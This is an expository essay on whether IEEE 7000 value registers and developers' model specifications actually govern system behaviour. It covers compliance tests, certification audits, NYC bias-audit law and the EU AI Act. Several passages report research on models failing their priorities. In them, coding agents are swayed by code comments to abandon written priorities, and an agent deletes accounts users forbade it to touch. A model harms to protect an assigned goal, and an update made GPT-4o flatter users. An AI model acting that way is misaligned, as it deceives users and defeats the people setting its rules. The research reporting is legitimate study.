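The retailer could pass this test with priorities that many people would reject. It might state that half its customers need not understand the notice, give its reasons, and record that the privacy advocates walked out. An auditor could then easily predict which tracker the retailer would build. She would also know what the advocates had objected to and could ask the retailer to respond.

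## Do the documented priorities govern what the system does?

If the retailer has recorded its priorities clearly, an auditor can predict which tracker it should have built. She still has to check whether the tracker in the shop works that way and whether customers are better off for it.

Take the requirement that an assistant reaches a customer within two minutes in nine out of ten calls. The retailer could make three different claims about it:

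| Claim | In the shop | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is traced to a value. | Fast arrival serves quick access to an assistant, which serves helpfulness. | The Value Register |
| The system meets the requirement. | Assistants do arrive within two minutes in nine out of ten calls. | Timed calls, including some on a busy Saturday |
| Meeting the requirement realizes the value in use. | Customers find what they came for and feel looked after. | Observation and interviews after launch |

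A complete register is good evidence that requirements were traced to values, because its purpose is to record that tracing. *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, by Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, quotes the standard's definition of a value-based system requirement as one "that is traceable from" EVRs, value clusters and core values. A requirement can meet that definition before anyone has written any code.

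A team has to test the system to find out whether it meets the requirement. Zimmermann and colleagues adapt IEEE 7000 for teams that build software in short cycles. In their version, the team asks at each review whether the EVRs were part of acceptance testing (the checks a product must pass before release) and whether those tests passed. A team can fill in every row of its register even if the answer to both questions is no.

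Passing a test doesn't show that customers benefit. If management times every call, assistants may arrive within two minutes and then hurry off to the next customer. Spiekermann and Winkler expect the organization to record in the register whether a validation period confirmed that the system created the intended value, but somebody still has to collect that evidence.

### What the reported projects measured

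The best-known example of VBE changing a design is Yoma, the UNICEF platform that connects young people with training and work. Its chief technology officer, who gave Spiekermann the estimate of an 80–85% change in design, thought VBE would serve stakeholders rather than what he called the normal "founder-mentality". Spiekermann and Winkler add that in their case studies the method typically led to a very different account of the technology's purpose, and often to a different architecture.

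The method quite plausibly changed the plans a lot, but Spiekermann and Winkler report nothing about what happened to Yoma's users afterwards. Showing that the new design realized its values would require comparing young people's experience of it with their experience of the old design or a similar platform.

The training provider ibis acam used VBE to assess the roll-out of an ERP system, which companies use to manage things like accounts and orders. The consultancy msg Plaut described the project on its news page and called digital humanism a factor in its success. The project went further than a classroom exercise because it involved real software in a working company. However, msg Plaut's account is not an independent evaluation, and assessing a roll-out is different from designing the system.

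Yvonne Hofstetter and Joseph Verbovszky applied the method to defence in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*. *Innere Führung* is the leadership doctrine of the German armed forces, which regards soldiers as citizens in uniform who remain bound by law and conscience. The doctrine gives a design team an unusually definite set of values to start from. A system in the field might still not respect those values, and outsiders would find it hard to check because armed forces keep so much secret.

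Nobody seems to have published measurements of outcomes after deployment for any of these three projects. The telemedicine start-up had no patients when the researchers studied it, so there were no patient outcomes to measure. There is some evidence that VBE changes what teams plan to build, but hardly any about how the finished systems affect people.

### Why a learned model is harder

An engineer can point to the setting that keeps the tracker off until a customer agrees. Suppose the retailer then adds a chat assistant to the app, built on another company's language model, and ranks honesty above sales in its value register. A customer asks whether a wool coat will keep her dry in heavy rain. The coat won't, but no line of code makes the assistant say so. Its answer depends on billions of numbers that the model's developer adjusted during training and on the retailer's written instructions.

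IEEE 7000 helps less here than with the tracker, because it has no specific guidance on algorithms and ISO/IEC/IEEE consider it less usable for generic products. A general-purpose model may answer shoppers' questions and also help pupils with homework. The retailer can still apply the standard to its own assistant, but it would be ranking values for a model that another company had already trained to have priorities of its own.

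Developers write some of these priorities down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Each section has one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are "root", "system", "developer", "user" and "guideline". The higher level takes precedence in a conflict. An instruction from the retailer would normally have developer-level authority, so it would override a customer's request but not OpenAI's root-level rules.

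Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgment. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had objected to Anthropic's approach in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), arguing that if the model itself decides how to balance conflicting principles, the company has not specified what the model should do when values conflict. This is a real problem for an auditor, but a rule for every conflict would cause problems too, as VBE's own example of the robot that betrays a dissident illustrates.

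Writing a priority down does not put it into the model. Anthropic trains Claude on documents that fit the constitution and on demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward some behaviours over others. Each stage can succeed only partly.

Rules in the text may also conflict with each other. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to look for pairs at the same level that no response could satisfy together. They confirmed five. For example, one rule requires the model to leave alone any part of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, while another requires code to run. If a user asks the model only to add comments to code that contains an error, it has to break one of these rules. Five conflicts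 is not many for 405 rules, although the search may have missed some.

Xie and colleagues also point out that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. An auditor who reads the current text may be reading priorities that the model never learned. Alan Chan of the research organization GovAI argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how closely the models follow them. Until developers report this in enough detail, outsiders can find out only by testing the models.

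### Tests with conflicting values

In the largest test of this kind, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use. They then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, without caveats, telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

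Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 diverse requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. On more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. That alone doesn't show that any model departed from its company's written priorities, because the companies' priorities differ.

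The researchers therefore tested whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judge models rated each answer against the specification, and an answer failed if at least two rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn at random from | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those on which the twelve models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
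| Those on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In about a quarter of ordinary conflicts, then, at least one model broke a specification its own developer had written. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the failures shared by all five models to the specification, because some requests set its principles against each other. They designed the requests to be difficult, so a shop's customers would presumably see such failures less often.

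The judges were themselves unreliable. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and one flagged 48% as problematic while the other two each flagged about 36%. For instance, they split over a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parents' request. One judge found nothing false in it, while another thought the omission itself was inaccurate, and two human auditors might well disagree in the same way.

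Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tried to be as generous as possible to the developers. They wrote 2,360 prompts to test individual statements from three companies' published guidelines, and let each company's own model judge its own answers. Anthropic's models still complied only 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. (For Google they used the rules of an older research system, Sparrow, so its score is the least informative.)

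Some of the failures reflected well on the models. One statement in OpenAI's specification tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only disclaimers and generic safety advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. A model that met this requirement perfectly would have served the underlying value worse, but an auditor who looked only at the compliance score would have preferred it.

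OpenAI has since published its own results in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the specification and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is solid progress since GPT-4o, even allowing for changes to the specification after OpenAI trained the older models. But the prompts are simple everyday ones, most of them don't involve conflicts between values, and the grader was another OpenAI model. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the clauses by importance.

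### Whether the written order makes the difference

A model can behave as the register requires for reasons unrelated to the register. If the developer has already trained the model to be honest, the retailer's assistant will admit that the coat isn't waterproof whether or not the retailer ranked honesty first. To find out whether the written priority governs the behaviour, a tester has to change the priority and check whether the behaviour changes.

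*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write software. Each model did 12 programming tasks under a written instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and then under the reverse instruction. In some runs, comments in the code urged the model to break the instruction. The researchers repeated each condition ten times.

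The models were much more likely to abandon some priorities than others. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency first but comments pressed for security, it broke the instruction more and more often, reaching a 100% violation rate by the ninth task. When it was told to put security first and comments pressed for efficiency, it mostly complied. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 dropped privacy when comments appealed to usefulness.

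The model's insistence on security is a problem for certification, even if many people would welcome it, because the written priority order did not decide the outcome. The drift was also gradual, so an assessor who tried only one or two tasks could have seen perfect compliance and stopped there.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, also reversed the written order while leaving the user's request unchanged, using ten values and five fairly small open models. For three of their 16 pairs of values, which value the instruction favoured largely predicted whether a model would violate that instruction. The models probably leaned towards one of the two values whatever the instruction was. The retailer may likewise find that it can easily rank privacy first, but that ranking helpfulness first has less effect than it expected.

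Written priorities often change a system's behaviour, but not always as intended. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas, with either no ethical text or one of three. The other models then scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 on four principles of medical ethics. A text based on World Health Organization guidance gave the best overall result for eight of the ten models, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. A certifier could not have predicted that drop by reading the text.

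Stronger wording is not a safe remedy. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an explicit rule that written procedures take "absolute and total precedence" over what the system remembers of a user's wishes. The most compliant model still broke the rule in 10% of conflicts over permissions. With another model, following the documented priority left users worse off. It had usually refused to do irreversible things that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts, but with the rule in place it did them in the great majority of runs.

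A model's answers about what it values are a poor guide to what it does. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts, and found that the order of their values changed. In the conflicts, the models gave more weight to established practice, personal choice and the welfare of people close at hand. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) therefore represents a model's priorities as a network that depends on context, not as a single list. If that is right, no single ranking in a register could fully describe the model, and the retailer should test the assistant on the kinds of questions its customers ask.

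### What 300 clean tests would support

Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 300 conflicts between honesty and sales, and the assistant never puts sales first. If it did so in at least 1% of such conflicts, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 tests would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The result therefore supports a violation rate below about 1% at 95% confidence.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives roughly the same limit, as long as that number is reasonably large. To support a rate below 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 clean tests. The lower rate may matter because, if customers raise 100,000 such conflicts a year, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 misleading answers.

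The calculation assumes that each test is independent, that each one reaches a decision, and that the judge notices every violation. The limit gets worse quickly if any of these fails:

| What happened in the 300 tests | Violation rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All 300 were decided, with no violations | Below 1.0% |
| All 300 were decided, with one violation | Below 1.6% |
| No violations, but the judge notices only half of them | Below 2.0% |
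| No violations, but only 100 conflicts were decided | Below 3.0% |
| No violations, but the 300 were 30 situations reworded ten times, and the rewordings made no difference | Below 9.5% |

There is a real danger that the system will leave some conflicts undecided. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied one open model that could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. When the model had to work through a simulated mailbox, it rarely did the harmful thing, mostly because it never reached the point of either doing it or refusing. If the shop's assistant answers "Please see the product page", it has neither misled the customer nor been honest with her, so the retailer should leave that answer out of the 300 and count it separately.

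Even 300 tests without a failure support the 1% limit only for conflicts like those tested. If every test were a single question about waterproofing, the results would be no evidence about a customer who asks whether a dress suits her, or about the fortieth message in a long conversation. The retailer should draw the conflicts at random from real customers' questions where it can, and deliberately add rare but serious ones. It should count the added ones separately, because mixing them in would make it unclear which population the 1% applies to.

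### Test results in the Value Register

EVR thresholds already give the register a natural place for such results. The entry for the chat assistant might look like this, with invented results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Priority and EVR | Honesty ranks above sales. The assistant tells a customer about any known drawback that bears on her question. |
| System tested | The exact version of the model, the retailer's written instructions and the product data |
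| Sample | 340 conflicts drawn at random from last month's questions, of which the assistant decided 300 |
| Judges | A language model, plus two people who read 60 of the answers without seeing its verdicts |
| Result | No violations, which supports a rate below about 1% for questions of this kind |
| Reversed order | With sales ranked above honesty in a test copy, the assistant hid a drawback in 12 of 300 conflicts |
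| Value in use | Share of coats that customers return because they were not as described |
| Valid until | Any change to the model or the instructions, and six months at most |

In this example, reversing the written order changed the assistant's behaviour in only 4% of conflicts. Its honesty therefore came mostly from the developer's training and only slightly from the retailer's ranking. The retailer should care about this, even if the customer doesn't, because the developer can change the training without asking the retailer.

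Ahmed and colleagues note that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more likely to flatter users, contrary to OpenAI's own specification. GPT-5.4 Thinking's compliance rate was 87%, compared with 89% for the older GPT-5 Thinking, which suggests that newer models are not always more compliant. With 596 prompts, though, a two-point gap could easily be chance.

After each update, the retailer should repeat the old conflicts and add new ones. Repeating the old ones allows a direct comparison, and adding new ones helps reveal whether somebody has adjusted the instructions just to pass the known tests. Suppose there were no violations in 300 tests before an update and three in 300 afterwards. If the update had changed nothing, all three would still fall in the later batch about one time in eight, so the numbers alone don't prove that the assistant has become worse. Somebody should also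 read the three answers. If the assistant told three different customers that a wool coat was waterproof, the retailer has a problem to fix even if the difference between the batches isn't statistically significant.

A short check can give an early warning. Yang and colleagues found that 30 dilemmas were enough to pick the same ethical text as all 400 in about 90% of cases. The retailer could run 30 conflicts on the morning of an update and the full 300 within the week. The short check could not support the 1% figure, because 30 tests without a failure support only a rate below about 10%.

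All this assumes that the retailer knows when the model has changed. If the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version, the retailer should do that and test each new version before switching to it. If the developer updates the model without notice, the retailer can't know how long any result in the register stays valid, and it should probably keep the assistant away from questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

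## What audits of a process reveal, and what the law accepts

Nobody seems to have measured whether products audited against IEEE 7000 treat people better than other products. Few organizations have used the standard, so there would be little to measure. But economists have studied older process standards in this way, and their results are a reasonable guide to what an IEEE 7000 certificate could be worth.

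### Safety certificates and injuries

The closest parallel is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis for ISO 45001. It required procedures, not results, so a factory could be certified and still have an above-average injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data for individual US workplaces. Certified workplaces tended to be safer, partly because those that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable workplaces. Certification also cut injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

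To estimate that second effect, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. This rules out many other explanations, such as a whole industry becoming safer. It can't entirely rule out the possibility that a new safety manager applied for the certificate and would have reduced accidents without it.

In an invented example, the average uncertified workplace has 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and workplaces about to apply for the certificate have 4. Certification reduces their injuries by 20%, to 3.2. A buyer comparing certified with uncertified suppliers sees a difference of 1.8, but only 0.8 of it comes from certification. The buyer can rely on the whole difference, since she only wants a safe supplier. A regulator considering making the certificate compulsory should expect a reduction of at most 0.8.

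An IEEE 7000 certificate could be informative in the same way, even if the process changed nothing. A retailer that volunteers for weeks of workshops probably cares about its customers more than most retailers do. But if large buyers began to demand the certificate, indifferent companies would get it too, and it would become weaker evidence that a company cares.

The safety results may not hold everywhere. In a small sample of six Iranian companies, three of them certified to OHSAS 18001, injuries were no lower overall in the certified years, and only one of the three certified companies improved after certification.

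Benefits can also be narrow. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and compared those that adopted the quality-management standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. This is unsurprising, because ISO 9001 is mainly about giving customers what they ordered. In the introduction to IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC/IEEE suggest that the standard can both strengthen a company's "value proposition" and help it avoid harm to values. A retailer could easily get the first benefit without the second if it did nothing for customers who have no smartphone.

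### When the audited firm pays the auditor

A company that wants a certificate normally chooses and pays its certifier. An auditor who fails too many companies may soon have no clients, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed qualified teams, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

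Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different arrangement for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
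- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new arrangement. Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

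Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the arrival of better auditors does not fully explain the difference. Training certifiers, or giving them a certificate in value-based engineering, would not by itself solve this problem.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Still, a certifier of IEEE 7000 would face much the same temptation to be lenient, and it would be easier to give in to, because an auditor who calls a thin consultation "adequate" may not even think she is being lenient, while a false emissions reading is a lie that an instrument can expose.

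Parts of the remedy would transfer well. An independent body could assign the auditor and collect the fee in advance. A second auditor could then telephone a random fifth of the workshop participants, without telling the first, and ask what they had said and whether anybody had discouraged them from speaking. If a shop assistant remembered objecting to the tracker but the register didn't record it, the first auditor would have to explain the omission.

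### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine them every year for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to applicants as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

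Nobody can tell how many of the employers for which no audit was found, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially" assists it, for example because its score outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether its own use meets that definition, so two companies could use the same software and honestly reach different answers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The term "null compliance" describes this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot know whether one was required.

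The published results were also suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8.

The tools may have been that fair, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. That would make commercial sense, because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, while a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. The researchers found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but could not establish why.

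According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also does not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect, how they interpret it, or whether they audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. IEEE 7000 could cause similar problems, because IEEE does not respond to requests to interpret its standards. If two auditors disagreed about whether a retailer had consulted enough people, they could not get an official answer.

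The problem persisted in New York. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public audit reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and made mistakes when it checked compliance.

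If certifiers publish only the IEEE 7000 audits that companies pass, the public can't tell how often companies fail. A simple defence would be to register every audit before it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A buyer could then see, for example, that a care-robot maker had started three audits and published one.

### Which lessons carry over to ethics

The lessons about auditors apply well to IEEE 7000 because they concern money and disclosure more than pollution or hiring. The 20% reduction in injuries does not carry over, because everyone involved in a safety certificate agrees that fewer injuries are better, while under IEEE 7000 each organization chooses its own order of values. Two telemedicine firms with opposite priorities could therefore both succeed by their own measures.

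Researchers could still count outcomes that almost everyone considers bad, such as customers who agreed to tracking without understanding it, but the study would have to be large. Suppose 30% of uncertified products cause a serious problem of this kind within a year and certification reduces that by a fifth, to 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 850 certified products and 850 uncertified ones. At the present rate of adoption, certifying that many could take a very long time.

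A panel is probably the nearest substitute for an outcome measure of the ranking itself. People with different political and moral views could read the priorities and reasons behind certified and uncertified products, without knowing which were which, and say whether they could accept them. If they usually agreed with one another and preferred the priorities of the certified products, that would be evidence in the certificate's favour. If they could not agree, there would be no outcome measure, and a larger sample would not provide one.

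### Harmonised standards in the EU

Regulators cannot wait for such a study, so lawmakers have to decide what evidence to accept in the meantime. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and, short of a ban, sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include systems in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and AI in some products that already need safety approval.

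The fashion shop's tracker would probably not be high-risk. It might become high-risk if the retailer used AI to evaluate its assistants by how quickly they reached customers, because that would be monitoring people at work.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, govern its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Some of these duties require value judgements. Under Article 9, for example, the risks that remain after all precautions have to be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold.

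Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. The European Commission asks a European standards body, usually CEN or CENELEC, to write a standard that supports a law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may use other methods, but they must then demonstrate that the system meets those requirements.

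The presumption matters more than usual because many high-risk systems need no outside certificate. In seven of the eight high-risk areas, the provider assesses its own system. In the eighth, biometrics, it can often do the same if it has applied harmonised standards in full. The wording of a standard may therefore be the main outside check on a company's judgement.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, due by April 2025, but the first major draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, largely because companies did not have the standards they needed in order to prepare. A published standard gives no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the Official Journal, where providers can check for it.

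Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enacted the postponement. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the eight areas now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the remaining high-risk duties in August 2028. The duties for those eight areas have not changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform was mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. According to the European Parliament timeline *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

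The delay does not cover the rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That rule has applied since 2 August 2026, so the retailer can't present its chat assistant as a member of staff.

IEEE 7000 has no formal role in this. IEEE is not one of the three European standards bodies. To gain a formal role, the international edition would have to become a European standard and then be referenced in the Official Journal. IEEE allows lawmakers to cite its standards, so a future role is possible.

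A provider could still use the threats recorded in a Value Register as a good starting point for the risk management that the Act requires, especially where stakeholders noticed a danger to their rights that engineers had missed. A market inspector might also find the register useful, but she would not have to presume from it that the system complies with the Act.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

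Companies often present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that they are ready for regulation. This management-system standard, published in December 2023, requires a company to set a policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it justifies the omission.

The standard does require a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, so it is closer to IEEE 7000 than its title suggests. But a certifier typically samples the company's systems to check that the management process works, and she might never look at the care robot. A certificate may also cover only one division of the company, so a buyer should read its scope.

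The certificate gives no presumption of conformity either. It concerns how a company manages AI in pursuit of its own objectives, while the AI Act addresses the risks a product creates for other people. CEN and CENELEC are therefore writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

The two standards would work reasonably well together. IEEE 7000 could produce the priorities for one product, and ISO/IEC 42001 could help ensure that someone still reviewed them after the project team had moved on, but neither certifier would have judged whether the priorities were right.

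### Disclosure by default

In principle, a committee writing harmonised standards could decide how much unequal treatment is fair, or how much privacy a safer nursing home is worth. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue against this in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Their complaint about standards is related to Mittelstadt's earlier criticism that lists of AI principles hide disagreement.

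They see three possible paths. First, standards bodies could answer the hard value questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so because their discussions are technical and tend to exclude the public. Second, they could write down whatever consensus already exists. That consensus may be wrong and usually doesn't settle the hard questions, so this path is less safe than it seems. The developer then has to decide what fairness requires, although everybody else may think the standard has settled it.

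They prefer "ethical disclosure by default", in which a standard would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the situation would use this information to make the value judgements. For the care robot, the maker might have to report how many minutes of human company residents lost each day, and how this differed between residents with and without regular visitors. The nursing home, its residents and their families could then decide whether the robot was acceptable there.

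IEEE 7000 already provides much of the documentation. A good register records priorities, participants and reasons, which is more than most companies disclose. But the standard does not specify a common set of results to publish, and each organization writes its own tests, so a family could not easily compare two robots.

A deeper difference is who decides. Under IEEE 7000, the maker's top management approves the ranking, which is close to what Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt dislike about the second path, though the maker at least leaves a record of its decision. To adopt their proposal, IEEE would have to treat that record less as a justification for a decision already made and more as information for someone else's decision.

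Disclosure has had its own problems in New York. Wright and colleagues' students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages of a website and often still didn't find the documents. None of the published reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Even if they had, somebody who needs a job may not be able to turn one down over an impact ratio. Disclosure seems more promising when the recipient, such as a hospital's purchasing department, has expertise and can refuse the product. It also needs legal backing, since a maker could otherwise disclose a terrible priority and keep it.

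### An ethics assurance argument

Even a reader with time and authority would struggle to tell which records in a 200-row register support which conclusion. Safety engineers address this problem with an assurance case, or safety case. They start with a claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a particular use, divide it into reasons and attach evidence to each. CertifAIEd's Case for Ethics resembles an assurance case.

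Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues adapt the method in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2023). The top-level claim is that using a system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. The supporting argument draws on four principles: the system should do good, avoid unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute the benefits and burdens fairly. Transparency supports all four. The paper's worked example is a hypothetical robotaxi service, so the pattern does not yet have a record of success.

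The care robot that takes over the evening round makes a good test, because neither the IEEE 7000 process nor the CertifAIEd criteria would probably have stopped it. Suppose the maker and the home claim that it is acceptable, in this home, to put efficiency above human contact in the evening. Their argument might look like this:

| Reason | Evidence they could offer | What IEEE 7000 records contribute | Open doubt |
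|---|---|---|---|
| Residents benefit, because the savings pay for more daytime staff. | Rotas and payroll before and after | The promise, as an organizational measure, but no proof that the home hired anyone | The owner may keep the savings next year. |
| Residents do not become lonelier. | Interviews before the robot arrives and three months later | Loneliness as a threat with a control, if somebody raised it | Residents with dementia may be unable to describe the change. |
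| Anyone can have a nurse instead. | A log of requests and how long each resident waited | The EVR, its threshold and perhaps a test result | Some residents will not ask, for fear of being a nuisance. |
| The residents who lose most also gain. | All of these results for residents without visitors | The stakeholder list and any recorded dissent | Extra staff may go to residents whose families complain. |
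| The daytime care is worth the lost conversation. | Reasons that residents and families can examine | Who decided, and the reasons they gave | Reasonable people may still disagree. |

The records are most useful in the third row, where the maker set a testable requirement. In the first two rows, an auditor can use them mainly to decide what to look for, and she has to gather the evidence from the home once the robot is in use. If the robot ran on a learned model, she would also want behavioural tests of the version installed there.

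No rota or interview could establish the last row, unlike the first four. The records can show that a named executive thought the exchange worthwhile and explained why. A resident's daughter may read the explanation, accept the first four rows and still reject the fifth. But she would know from the explanation what she disagrees with, which she would not learn from a certificate.

The column of doubts is the easiest to fill in badly, since the people making the argument want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". The team behind the care robot could easily make the same assumption about a product it is proud of. Somebody who doesn't work for the maker or the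 home should write the doubts, preferably after spending a few evenings at the home.

The argument also needs to specify what happens if its conditions are not met. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that the IEEE 7000 series and the AI Act often lack enforceable controls. He proposes "gates" that block an AI system's release or send it back when it misses a threshold, though he has not yet tested whether they work better than existing methods. The home could adopt a simple version by agreeing in advance to restore the evening round if the extra daytime staff have not started within three months.
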